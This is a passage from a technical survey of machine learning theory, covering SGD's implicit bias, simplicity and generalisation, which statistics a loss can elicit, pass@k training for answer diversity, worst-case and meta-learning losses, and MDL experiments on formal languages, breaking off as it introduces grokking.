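Researchers have found such hidden regularisers in several other problems, some of which Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021) describe in *SGD*. In matrix factorisation, for example, the hidden regulariser is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Later work on deeper factorisations found that no norm fits and that training tends towards low-rank solutions. These results suggest a general way to explain why SGD works on a problem, which is to find the regulariser it implicitly minimises. Two sets of negative results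 limit how far this approach can go.

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, studied problems in which the loss on every example is a convex function of the weights. With $n$ examples and a suitable step size, SGD's expected loss on such problems is provably at most a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$ above the best possible. They asked whether SGD's solutions also minimise some regulariser.

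Their basic construction has two weights, and its minimisers are all the points $(\alpha, 1)$ with $\alpha \ge 0$. Starting from zero, the nearest minimiser is $(0, 1)$. But the loss is

$$\tfrac12 \min_{\alpha \ge 0}\, (w-v)^\top \Sigma\, (w-v), \qquad v = (\alpha, 1),\quad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

and its gradient at the start pushes the weights to the right as well as up. Later the gradient points straight up, so nothing undoes the sideways movement. With very small steps, gradient descent ends at about $(0.19, 1)$.

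In a second problem, the loss is half the squared straight-line distance to the line $w_2 = 1$, and gradient descent does end at $(0, 1)$. This end point and the one from the first problem are minimisers of both losses. If gradient descent always reached the minimiser with the smallest value of some fixed regulariser $R$, then $R$ would have to be equal at the two points. But a strongly convex $R$, such as the squared length, is lower halfway between them, and the halfway point is also a minimiser of both losses. So no strongly convex $R$ can account for both end points.

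Dauber and colleagues extend this to nearly every regulariser, excluding degenerate cases such as a constant. For each one, there is a data distribution on which some other point has a lower regulariser value than SGD's solution and a training loss at least as low. SGD therefore has no implicit regulariser that works for all distributions.

They then allow the regulariser to depend on the distribution, though not on the particular sample. When there are about as many weights as examples, or more, there is a single distribution on which each strongly convex regulariser fails with probability at least one in ten. For general regularisers, they construct a distribution where the solutions that do at least as well as SGD's on both training loss and the regulariser $R$ form a set so large that belonging to it does not guarantee good performance on new data without further knowledge of the problem.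 SGD's own solution still has its usual guarantee, so its success must have another explanation.

Kale and colleagues consider this separation too weak. SGD can miss the regularised minimum by a vanishingly small amount, and in that setting learning with a squared-length penalty works just as well as SGD. They therefore require only the expected loss to be convex, not the loss on each example. They prove that, for any regulariser chosen before seeing the data, there is a problem that SGD learns at the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate but on which the regularised minimiser stays worse than the best solution by at least a constant, however many examples there are. Choosing the strength of the penalty after seeing the data does not help.

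Their construction uses many more weights than examples. Each example has a random string $x$ of zeros and ones and a sign $y$, which is positive with probability 0.6. The loss is

$$y\,\|(w - e_1)\odot x\|,$$

where $e_1$ has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Averaged over all examples, this is smallest at $w = e_1$. But with more than $2^n$ weights, there is a good chance that some position in $x$ is 1 in every negative example of the sample and 0 in every positive one. A large weight there makes the training loss very negative and the expected loss high. A squared-length penalty strong enough to hold that weight down also pulls the solution away from $e_1$ and toward zero. A single pass of SGD avoids the trap because it uses each example once, so each step follows the gradient of the expected loss on average.

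The problem in the theorem depends on the regulariser, so the theorem does not give one problem that defeats every regulariser. The theorem also has to exclude regularisers that depend freely on the sample, because a trainer could define one that is zero at SGD's output and huge everywhere else. Within those limits, it rules out any general way of rewriting SGD's effect as a fixed term added to the loss.

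It does not refute the margin theorems, which cover specific models and losses. The constructions are also artificial. Kale and colleagues give one for a two-layer network with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), where SGD learns but minimising the training loss fails. However, the network's first layer gives each input a single separate weight. They say it would be a stretch to expect practical networks to resemble their constructions.

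### Optimiser or architecture?

Many researchers think trained networks do well on new data because training favours simple functions. They disagree about whether that bias comes from the optimiser or the architecture.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) traces much of the debate to an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017), who replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. Popular networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly. With the original labels, the same networks fitted the training set and also did well on test images.

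Therefore, neither the architecture nor SGD can prevent memorisation. Classical learning theory explains good test performance by limits on what the model can fit, but a model that can fit random labels has no useful limit of this kind. If training favours simple functions, it can only do so among solutions that fit the data, and a sufficiently irregular dataset can override this preference.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common regularisers: penalties on large weights, random alterations of the training images, and dropout, which disables random units during training. Test accuracy fell slightly but remained very good. With the regularisers on, the networks could usually still fit random labels very well. Something other than these regularisers must therefore be the main reason that training on real data reaches solutions that work well on test data.

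SGD may be what selects among equally good solutions, because in linear regression it provably finds the one of smallest length. But *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2020) found that SGD can end at poor solutions. Liu and colleagues first trained image classifiers on random labels, then continued training on the correct ones. Without explicit regularisation, the networks fitted the correct labels but did badly on test images. With regularisation, the initial training on random labels did no harm.

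This is compatible with the finding that regularisers matter little in ordinary training. SGD's bias depends on where it starts, as in the two-weight example, and a network that has memorised random labels is a very unusual starting point. Regularisers can move the weights away from it.

The architecture may explain why training reaches good solutions. If most settings of the weights that fit the data compute good functions, almost any search would find one. Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by searching for weights without using gradients. In their simplest method, they repeatedly drew all the weights at random until a network classified every training example correctly. On problems with few training examples, these networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

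This is strong evidence that gradient descent is not necessary for good test performance, at least on very small training sets. It is much weaker evidence about large ones, because random guessing quickly becomes impossible as the set grows. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of getting each two-class example right, finding one that got 20 out of 20 right would take about a million draws. For 1,000 examples, the number of draws would have about 300 digits. Solutions that are typical for 20 examples might also not be typical for a million.

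Other work also points to the architecture. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney and colleagues attribute the preference for simple functions to ReLU units. Mingard and colleagues describe a built-in preference for functions with short descriptions.

Both explanations can be true. In the two-weight example, changing the norm moved the solution from $(1, 2)$ to $(0, 2.5)$, and writing each weight as a product of two factors had almost the same effect with the norm unchanged. Varying only the optimiser can show whether it matters for a particular network and dataset, but cannot show that the bias comes from the optimiser in general.

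### Why should simple solutions be right?

Even if training favours simple functions, that does not explain why such functions should be accurate on new data. The usual answer is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this answer relies for its credibility on a different result.

In classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of models. A class is simple if it can fit only a limited range of possible labellings, and theorems guarantee that if the class is simple enough for the amount of data, training error will probably be close to expected error for every model in it. This guarantee doesn't depend on how complicated the individual models are, so a small class of complicated functions has it too. The class of functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ is not simple in this sense, even though it has only one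 adjustable number, because as classifiers these functions can fit arbitrarily large sets of labels.

Explanations based on implicit bias rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, such as its smoothness, small weights or short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting any of these properties to accuracy on new data. Bounds based on weight norms or margins use the norm to define a class of models, and are typically too loose to be informative for models that fit their data perfectly. Some bounds based on compression are informative, but only if the models that fit the data are compressible in the chosen encoding.

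Simplicity in this sense also depends on how one describes the problem. In the two-weight example, $(1, 2)$ is the shortest solution and $(0, 2.5)$ has the fewest nonzero weights. Even the function given by the shortest solution changes with the units, though the underlying data and the optimiser stay the same. If the trainer records the first input in units ten times smaller, the training example becomes $(10, 2)$, and gradient descent from zero ends at about $(0.48, 0.10)$. The old input $(1, 0)$ is now $(10, 0)$, and the prediction for it rises from 1 to 4.8.

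The same gap affects a popular explanation of why larger networks often do better. Belkin and colleagues found in 2019 that test error can rise as models become just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then fall again as they grow further. They argued that larger models can represent smoother functions that fit the data, and that training selects one of the smoothest. This explains the fall only if smoother functions are closer to the true function.

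*Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes a more ambitious version of the simplicity account, that deep learning succeeds by searching for compact algorithms built from reusable parts. It cites networks whose weights researchers have decoded into such algorithms. But according to the essay itself, these cases do not establish a consistent bias toward simplicity or explain how gradient descent would find the algorithms efficiently.

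Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to close the gap. One is to assume that the world is simple, but that is hard to defend in general and does not specify which measure of simplicity to use. Another is that people may introduce simple patterns into datasets when they collect and organise data. A more modest approach is to study one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that photographs have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

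One advantage of the local approach is that researchers can test it. The evidence so far suggests that no single bias suits every task. Teney and colleagues report that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

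## Which properties can be rewritten as a loss

If no implicit bias suits every task, a trainer may prefer to write the wanted property into the loss itself. People often object that a loss "cannot express" the property, but that phrase covers several different obstacles. There may be no loss on a single output that has its minimum at the right value. The property may belong to a set of outputs, or have to hold on inputs that nobody has sampled, or concern tasks outside the training data. In each case some change to the loss brings at least part of the property within reach. (Properties of the weights themselves need penalty terms.)

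### Statistics of the data

Suppose a network predicts a number, and the same input can come with different targets. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss determines which summary of those targets the network should output. If it outputs $r$ and the target $Y$ has mean $\mu$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-Y)^2] = (r-\mu)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(Y),$$

which is smallest at $r=\mu$. If half the targets are 0 and half are 1, the best output is 0.5, even though 0.5 is never the right answer. Under absolute error the best output is the median instead.

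A loss *elicits* a statistic if, for every distribution under consideration, only the statistic's true value minimises the expected loss. A statistic is *elicitable* if some loss elicits it. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, credits the term to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham and the idea to unpublished 1985 work by Osband.

Gneiting also simulated what happens when the loss does not match the desired statistic. A "statistician" who knew the process generating a volatile asset price forecast its true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05 and an "optimist" always forecast 5. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had by far the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, and the optimist had the lowest error when it was divided by the forecast.

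No loss elicits the variance. Suppose some loss $\ell(r, y)$ did. If $Y$ is always 0, the variance is 0, so $r=0$ must be the only minimiser of $\ell(r,0)$. If $Y$ is always 1, the variance is again 0, so $r=0$ must also be the only minimiser of $\ell(r,1)$. Now let $Y$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\ell(r,0)+\tfrac12\,\ell(r,1),$$

and since $r=0$ minimises both terms, it minimises their sum. But the variance of this mixture is 0.25, so the loss does not elicit it after all.

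The same argument works for any statistic that takes one value on two distributions and a different value on a mixture of them. Osband's condition, which excludes such statistics, is necessary but not sufficient for elicitability.

The usual fix is to give the network two outputs and train them with the loss $(r_1-y)^2+(r_2-y^2)^2$. This elicits the means of $Y$ and $Y^2$, and the variance is $r_2-r_1^2$. In the example both outputs are 0.5, so the variance is $0.5-0.25=0.25$.

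Frongillo and Kash (2015) therefore ask in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* how many outputs a statistic needs, rather than whether it is elicitable. They must restrict which intermediate outputs count, because a single real number could encode an entire distribution in its digits. Under their restriction, the variance needs exactly two outputs. Jia's single-author preprint, *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation* (2026), proves their conjecture for higher moments on a broad class of distributions, showing that the mean of $(Y-\mu)^n$ needs exactly $n$ outputs. The number of outputs needed can therefore grow without limit, even for statistics with short formulas.

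When there are finitely many possible targets, cross-entropy elicits the whole distribution. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) points out that one can then compute any other property from that distribution, elicitable or not. The proof that no loss elicits the variance therefore doesn't prevent a language model from learning any statistic of the next word. When no loss elicits a statistic of the data, the network usually needs more outputs to learn it.

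These results describe the exact minimum of the expected loss, but they do not guarantee that training on a finite sample gets near it. The loss also does not reward a network for keeping more information than its outputs need. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that a representation is good enough for a loss if it preserves the statistic that the loss elicits. For example, a network trained on squared error can discard everything about an input except what determines the mean target.

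### Losses on two observations

Another way to obtain the variance is to score one output against two targets. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent draws for the same input, $\frac12(y_1-y_2)^2$ equals the variance on average. So the loss

$$\left(r-\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2\right)^2$$

elicits the variance with a single output, as Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, observed. In the example with targets 0 and 1, two draws differ half the time, and half of one half is 0.25.

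Most datasets have only one target per input, so Casalaina-Martin and colleagues substitute the targets of nearby inputs. They give an example where this works much better than fitting the two means separately. The substitution can help when the mean changes in a complicated way from input to input but the variance does not.

The same approach gives a loss for diversity. A simple measure of repetition is the probability that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If a model compares time to a river in 80% of its answers, two independent answers will both use the river 64% of the time. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show that a loss computed on one observation at a time needs at least as many outputs to elicit this probability as to elicit the whole distribution, but a loss computed on two observations needs only one output. The shortage of repeated targets doesn't matter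 here either, because a trainer can draw as many answers from the model as the budget allows.

### When a threshold is enough

Many measures of a classifier's performance also depend on several examples at once. Ranking quality, for example, is often measured as the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive example scores higher. A positive example that scores 0.6 ranks above negative examples that score 0.2 but below those that score 0.9, so its contribution can't be calculated from its own score and label alone.

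The F-measure, or F1, is popular when positive cases are rare. If a classifier finds $tp$ true positives, raises $fp$ false alarms and misses $fn$ positive cases, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp+fp+fn}.$$

The numerator of F1 is twice the number of true positives, and the denominator is the number of cases labelled positive plus the number that are actually positive. Labelling one more case positive therefore adds 1 to the denominator and, if that case is positive with probability $s$, adds $2s$ to the numerator on average. In a large batch this raises F1 only if $2s$ exceeds the current F1, so the best rule is to label a case positive when $s$ is above half the best achievable F1.

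Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove this rule and illustrate it in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. An example with probability 0.1 of being positive should be labelled positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other example has probability 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same example should be labelled negative. The right label for one example depends on the others, which is why F1 does not split into an average of per-example losses.

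Training on a per-example loss can still lead to the best F1. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that no classifier beats one that applies the right threshold to the true probabilities, and that any score that ranks cases in the same order works equally well. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (2018) extends the result to a very broad class of performance measures. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities, so the trainer can use it as usual and choose the threshold afterwards. The true probabilities also give the best possible ranking.

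This works only if the model can learn the probabilities well enough. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tested several linear classifiers on an artificial dataset with 100,000 examples and a best possible F1 of 67.5%. Without a tuned threshold, the best classifier reached 58.0%. After threshold tuning, two kinds of support vector machine (a classifier that maximises a margin) reached the optimum, but logistic regression, the linear model trained on cross-entropy, reached only 56.5%. The true probabilities did not have the linear form it assumes. One of the successful methods used a per-example loss that weighted misses and false alarms differently, so logistic regression's failure is not evidence that F1 needs a set-level loss.

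Optimising F1 exactly can also give unwanted results. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier has no information about a label, it maximises expected F1 by applying the label to every example. In their case study, which involved tagging biomedical articles from a set of 26,853 terms, this meant predicting rare terms very often.

### Rewards for sets of answers

A threshold cannot turn one repeated answer into several different ones. This problem is most common in *reinforcement learning*, where a language model generates answers, a program or another model rewards each one, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The standard objective is the expected reward of a single answer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that no per-output quality metric can reveal a loss of variety.

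Suppose two answers both earn a reward of 1. The expected reward is 1 whether the model alternates between them or always gives the same one, so the objective does not penalise variety among equally good answers. Trainers usually also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, $\beta$ times a measure of the difference between the two distributions called the KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution. If the original model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and $R(y)$ is its reward, the new probability is proportional to

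$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep their original probability ratio. But the exponential magnifies small differences in reward. With $\beta=0.01$, the probability of an answer with reward 1 increases by a factor of about 22,000 relative to that of an answer with reward 0.9.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from a result of this kind that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer that was possible before stays possible. This guarantee is weak, since an answer with a probability of one in a billion still counts as possible. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy.

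The model may also be unable to represent the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a toy model that chooses each symbol by looking only at the previous one. With each of eight random starting models, nearly all outputs became valid but lost almost all their variety. Another setting of the same model came much closer to the intended distribution, though only 43% of its outputs were valid.

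An alternative is to reward a set of answers together. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a model can use method A, which solves 60% of problems, or method B, which solves the other 40%, and can't tell in advance which will work. To maximise success on one attempt, it should always use A, but then a second attempt adds nothing. If the reward is pass@2, the best policy is to choose A with probability 0.6 each time. At least one attempt then succeeds on 76% of problems, but a single attempt succeeds on only 52%, down from 60%.

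Training on this objective requires its gradient. In reinforcement learning, the usual estimate multiplies each sampled answer's reward by the gradient of the log of its probability, then averages over answers. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, keep this procedure and change only the rewards. They sample $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and credit each answer for every group of $k$ that includes it and has at least one correct member. They prove that this gradient estimate is correct on average.

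With four attempts and $k=2$, a correct attempt has weight 1/2. If only one attempt is correct, each incorrect one has weight 1/6, because it shares one of the six pairs with the correct attempt. If two are correct, the weight of an incorrect attempt rises to 1/3. If three are correct, every pair includes a correct attempt, and all four attempts have weight 1/2. Training therefore favours correct answers less strongly as the model becomes likely to succeed within $k$ tries. *RSPO* (2025) gives the example of a model that is right half the time and has ten attempts, so its chance of failing all ten is below one in a thousand.

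Walder and Karkhanis tested the method on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. They compared ordinary training ($k=1$) with training for $k=8$ and with entropy regularisation, a general bonus for randomness.

| Model and training | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, $k=1$ | 51.15% | 56.83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, $k=8$ | 48.63% | 61.88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, entropy bonus | 48.51% | 58.18% |
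| Gemma 2 9B, $k=1$ | 22.24% | 42.59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, $k=8$ | 20.69% | 48.37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, entropy bonus | 20.85% | 43.95% |

Training for success within eight attempts raised the success rate within sixteen attempts by five to six points and lowered the single-attempt rate by about two. The entropy bonus lowered the single-attempt rate by about as much but raised the sixteen-attempt rate far less, probably because it rewards all variety and not just the kind that solves more problems. The paper also reports that changing $k$ during training can improve both rates. The results come from two fairly small models from 2024, but the trade-off matches the two-method example. Later work has concentrated on steadier estimates of the same gradient, for example *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026).

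Pass@k does not reward diversity for its own sake. If comparing time to a river counts as a correct answer, a model that always makes that comparison gets a perfect score for every $k$. *Poly-EPO* (2026) gives a more general method, which estimates the gradient for any score that is assigned to a set of answers and does not depend on their order. A trainer could use it to reward quality and variety together, which is also the aim of *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026).

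The remaining difficulty is measuring diversity. A loss built on the similarity scores that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised would penalise some real differences and might reward superficial ones. Diversity can therefore be written as a loss, but only through a proxy.

### Searching for the worst input

An average over random examples is poorly suited to properties that have to hold on every input. No loss even elicits the maximum of a distribution. Take a distribution whose maximum is 1, and mix in the value 10 with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. The maximum jumps from 1 to 10, but the expected loss of each report hardly changes. If 10 is the best report for every positive $\varepsilon$, it must be at least as good as 1 when $\varepsilon$ is zero, so 1 is not the unique best report for the original distribution. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) is about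 limits of this kind.

A weaker requirement, as in the method that *Just Train Twice* describes, is a low average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. In finance this quantity is called conditional value-at-risk. Gneiting shows that it is not elicitable either, although Frongillo and Kash note that a few outputs together are enough. For training there is a convenient formula. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, the average over the worst fraction is

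$$\min_t\left[\,t+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max(\ell_i-t,\,0)\right].$$

For a fixed $t$, this is again an average over examples, so the trainer only has to adjust one extra number, $t$, along with the weights. With losses 0, 0, 0 and 4 and $\alpha=\frac12$, the minimum is at $t=0$ and equals 2, the average of the two largest losses. But this objective still covers only the examples in the training set.

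To go beyond them, a *worst-case loss* adds a search. For each training example, the search looks through a set of allowed inputs for the one on which the model does worst, and the training step then lowers the loss there:

$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x'\in N(x_i)}\ \ell\big(f_w(x'),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $N(x_i)$ might contain every input that differs from $x_i$ by at most 0.5 in each coordinate. In the earlier regression with the training input $(1,2)$, the solutions $(1,2)$, $(5/3,5/3)$ and $(0,2.5)$ all have the same ordinary loss. Their largest errors over this neighbourhood are 1.5, about 1.67 and 1.25, so their worst-case losses differ.

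Among these three, the worst-case loss favours $(0,2.5)$, which is wrong if the true rule is $y=x_1+2x_2$, because the output should then change when either input does. A worst-case loss enforces the property the trainer specified, whether or not the task has it.

For a linear model, the worst input can be found exactly. For a large network, the search usually follows the gradient with respect to the input and may stop at an input that is bad but not the worst. A low value then shows only that this search found no serious violation. Proving that none exists requires a separate verification procedure.

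The inner search can also use properties that can be checked without knowing the right answers. For example, an addition network should give the same output for $a+b$ and $b+a$, and the search can look for violations among numbers of any length without labels. This constrains the network on four-digit sums even if all its labelled examples have three digits. But a network that answers 0 to every longer sum also satisfies the constraint.

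More complicated requirements need a translation from logic into numbers. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) compares several such translations. One of them, DL2, turns the requirement $a\le b$ into the penalty $\max(a-b,0)$ and adds the penalties for two requirements joined by "and".

The choice of translation affects training, because two losses for logically identical requirements can push the weights in different directions. Suppose scores run from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and two requirements have scores 0.2 and 0.5. If "and" takes the smaller score, raising 0.5 to 0.9 changes nothing, so the gradient doesn't reflect progress on that requirement. If "and" multiplies the scores, the same change raises the total from 0.10 to 0.18, but stating a requirement twice changes its score, from 0.5 to 0.25. Affeldt and colleagues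 cite a proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no version of "and" can increase with progress on each part and also be unaffected by repetition and grouping.

### Treating a whole task as one example

None of these losses scores the ability to work out a new rule from a few cases. *Meta-learning* does, by changing what counts as an example. Each training example becomes a small task $j$ with a set of worked cases $S_j$ and a set of held-out questions $Q_j$. The network sees the worked cases and then answers the questions, and its loss is

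$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \frac{1}{|Q_j|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q_j}\ell\big(f_w(x;S_j),\,y\big).$$

If every task has a different rule, the network can reach a low loss only by using a task's worked cases to answer questions that are not among them. The loss therefore measures generalisation within a task.

Lake and Baroni used this method in 2023 to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 objection that neural networks cannot combine known parts systematically as people do. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on many small invented languages whose words changed meaning from task to task. On new instructions, it was about as accurate as human participants and made similar mistakes. But on other benchmarks it failed when the right output was longer than any in training, or when the sentence structure was new.

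McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used meta-learning to choose a network's bias, drawing the training tasks from a Bayesian model that favours certain kinds of formal language. The trained network learned new formal languages from few examples, much as the Bayesian model does, and could also learn from a large body of ordinary English text. The choice of tasks gave the network a bias that would otherwise have depended on the architecture and optimiser.

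An ordinary language-model loss can have a similar effect. Elmoznino and colleagues make the case in *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) through a method of data compression called *prequential coding*. A sender transmits a series of labels one at a time. Before each label, the sender and receiver both train the same model on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next one. A label that the model gives probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so the whole message takes

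$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{p_i(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

bits, where $p_i$ is the model trained on the first $i-1$ examples. Every example is scored before the model learns from it.

Suppose there are 20 different inputs with yes-or-no labels. A learner that only memorises has to guess every new label, so its message length is 20 bits. Another learner guesses three labels, works out the rule, and then needs 0.05 bits for each of the other 17, for a message length of 3.85 bits. Both can end with almost no error on the 20 examples, so message length distinguishes them much better than the final training loss does.

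The message also transmits the final model, because the receiver can retrain it from the labels. So if the message is short, both the data and the model have short descriptions, given the learning method. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this to estimate the description length of the model alone.

A language model given a list of examples from one task also predicts each label using the earlier examples. The sum of its cross-entropy losses on those labels is exactly the prequential message length. The network's weights stay fixed as it processes the list, so the learning method is whatever the network computes from the examples. Training on many such lists therefore rewards networks that learn rules from few examples, and by the compression argument it favours simple rules.

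The argument leaves out the learning method, which a complete description must include. If a network's weights already stored the answers to one dataset, the message for that dataset would be very short even though the network had found nothing simple. Training on many different tasks makes storing the answers harder, since the same weights have to serve every task. Simplicity here also depends on what the network already computes, so the argument still faces the problem Sterkenburg and colleagues raise, that a simple rule need not be the right one.

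Even with meta-learning, the training tasks are finite in number, and the loss does not include the network's outputs on any other task. Suppose each task is addition in a different number base, with three-digit sums as worked examples and four-digit sums as questions. Generalising from three digits to four then lowers the loss, even in a base that appeared in no earlier task. A trainer can add tasks that go from four digits to five, and from five to six. If the tasks stop there, a network that adds correctly up to six digits but fails at seven has the same loss as one that adds numbers of any length.

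## Experiments on whether small networks learn the general rule

Researchers test whether trained networks compute a general rule by using small tasks whose rule they know exactly. They can then check the networks' answers on inputs outside the training data.

Most of these experiments start from random weights. If the network fails to learn the rule, either training could not find it or training favoured a different solution. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* by starting from networks that already followed the rule perfectly.

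### Starting from a perfect solution

Their tasks are *formal languages*, sets of strings defined by exact rules. One, Dyck-1, consists of well-matched brackets such as (()()). A random process generates the strings. While any bracket is open, the next symbol closes one with probability 2/3 and opens another with probability 1/3. A recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time and carries information forward, has to predict each next symbol. A perfect network counts the open brackets and outputs the exact probabilities.

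Abudy and colleagues then optimised the networks further on 500 strings, under four different objectives. One was cross-entropy alone, with a cap on the size of the network. Two others added standard penalties on the weights, either L1 (the sum of their absolute values) or L2 (the sum of their squares). The fourth was *minimum description length* (MDL), which minimises

$$|H| + |D{:}H|.$$

Here $|D{:}H|$ is the total cross-entropy on the training data, which is also the number of bits needed to encode the data using the network's predictions. $|H|$ is the number of bits needed to write down the network itself, including its units, connections and weights. The code stores each weight as a fraction, so 0.02234 (1117/50,000) has a longer code than 0.1 (1/10), even though it is smaller. L1 and L2 penalties depend only on the size of the weights, so they do not stop a network from storing a lot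 of information in the digits of a few small weights.

Gradient descent cannot minimise $|H|$, because code length does not change smoothly. Moving a weight from 1/10 to 1001/10,000 changes its value by 0.0001 but makes its code much longer, and a network cannot gain a fraction of a unit. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score better. The changes could affect both weights and architecture. The first population contained one perfect network among random ones.

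The test set for Dyck-1 contained every valid string of up to ten symbols, weighted by its true probability. The table compares the selected networks' losses with those of the perfect rule.

| Objective | Training loss | Test loss | Length of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 2.5% lower | 15.1% higher | 353 bits |
| With L2 | 4.2% lower | 10.7% higher | 1,140 bits |
| With L1 | 3.6% lower | 7.5% higher | 753 bits |
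| MDL | equal | 0.1% higher | 113 bits |

Under every objective except MDL, the search abandoned the perfect network for one that fitted the training strings better and the language worse.

This can happen because a finite sample rarely matches the true probabilities exactly. Suppose a bracket is open at 300 points in the training strings, and the next symbol closes it at 210 of them instead of the expected 200. Predicting the true probability of 2/3 gives a total loss of 184.0, while predicting 0.7 gives 183.3. The perfect rule therefore does not minimise the training loss, and a search that minimises this loss well enough will move away from it. Addition is different because every sum has only one right answer, so the perfect rule is among the rules that minimise the loss.

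MDL kept the rule on Dyck-1 because fitting the training strings more closely adds more bits to the network's encoding than it saves on the strings. The L2 network saves 65 bits on the training strings, but the network itself takes 1,027 more bits to encode.

The exact sizes of the larger gaps mean little. All three networks assigned zero probability to some symbol that did occur, which makes the true test loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with $10^{-10}$, so each error of this kind adds about 33 bits to the loss, and a different constant would have given different percentages.

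It is also unsurprising that MDL kept the perfect Dyck-1 network, since an earlier MDL search had found it. Two networks that Abudy and colleagues built by hand are a better test. One handles nested sums and the other a tiny fragment of English. MDL shortened both by more than half, with test losses 0.4% below and 2.0% above the optimum. But the shortened English network also gave zero probability to a possible word. On Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket, MDL replaced a perfect 579-bit network with a 327-bit one whose test loss was 2.0% higher. MDL can therefore also select an approximation over the exact rule if the approximation is short enough.

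When the genetic algorithm could change only the weights, the Dyck-1 gaps shrank to between 1.1% and 1.3% for the three standard objectives. But on nested sums, the gap grew from 7.0% to 21.3% without a penalty and from 1.4% to 5.1% with L2. The gap under MDL stayed below 1% on all six languages.

The results with gradient descent are much weaker evidence. Abudy and colleagues took perfect networks for three of the languages and trained them with Adam for 1,000 passes through the data. On Dyck-1, the test gap started at 0.8% and ended at 1.0% without a penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. But L1 and L2 also made the training fit more than 1% worse, so these networks were not overfitting. The penalties had pulled the weights away from a working solution, and the team tried them at only one strength. Without a penalty, the network hardly changed. All of these experiments used a single random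 seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices).

Abudy and colleagues argue that when gradient descent generalises, it may be because it minimises the loss imperfectly. Their Dyck-1 results fit this idea, since the genetic algorithm lowered the training loss much further than gradient descent did, and the resulting network no longer followed the general rule. But imperfect minimisation can't be the whole explanation, because in one well-studied case, longer training helps a network generalise even after it fits its training data.

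### Grokking on modular addition

Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that some small networks first fit their training data perfectly but do badly on everything else, then generalise almost perfectly after much more training. They called this *grokking*. The usual task is addition modulo 113, which subtracts 113 from any sum of 113 or more. Researchers train the network on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest.

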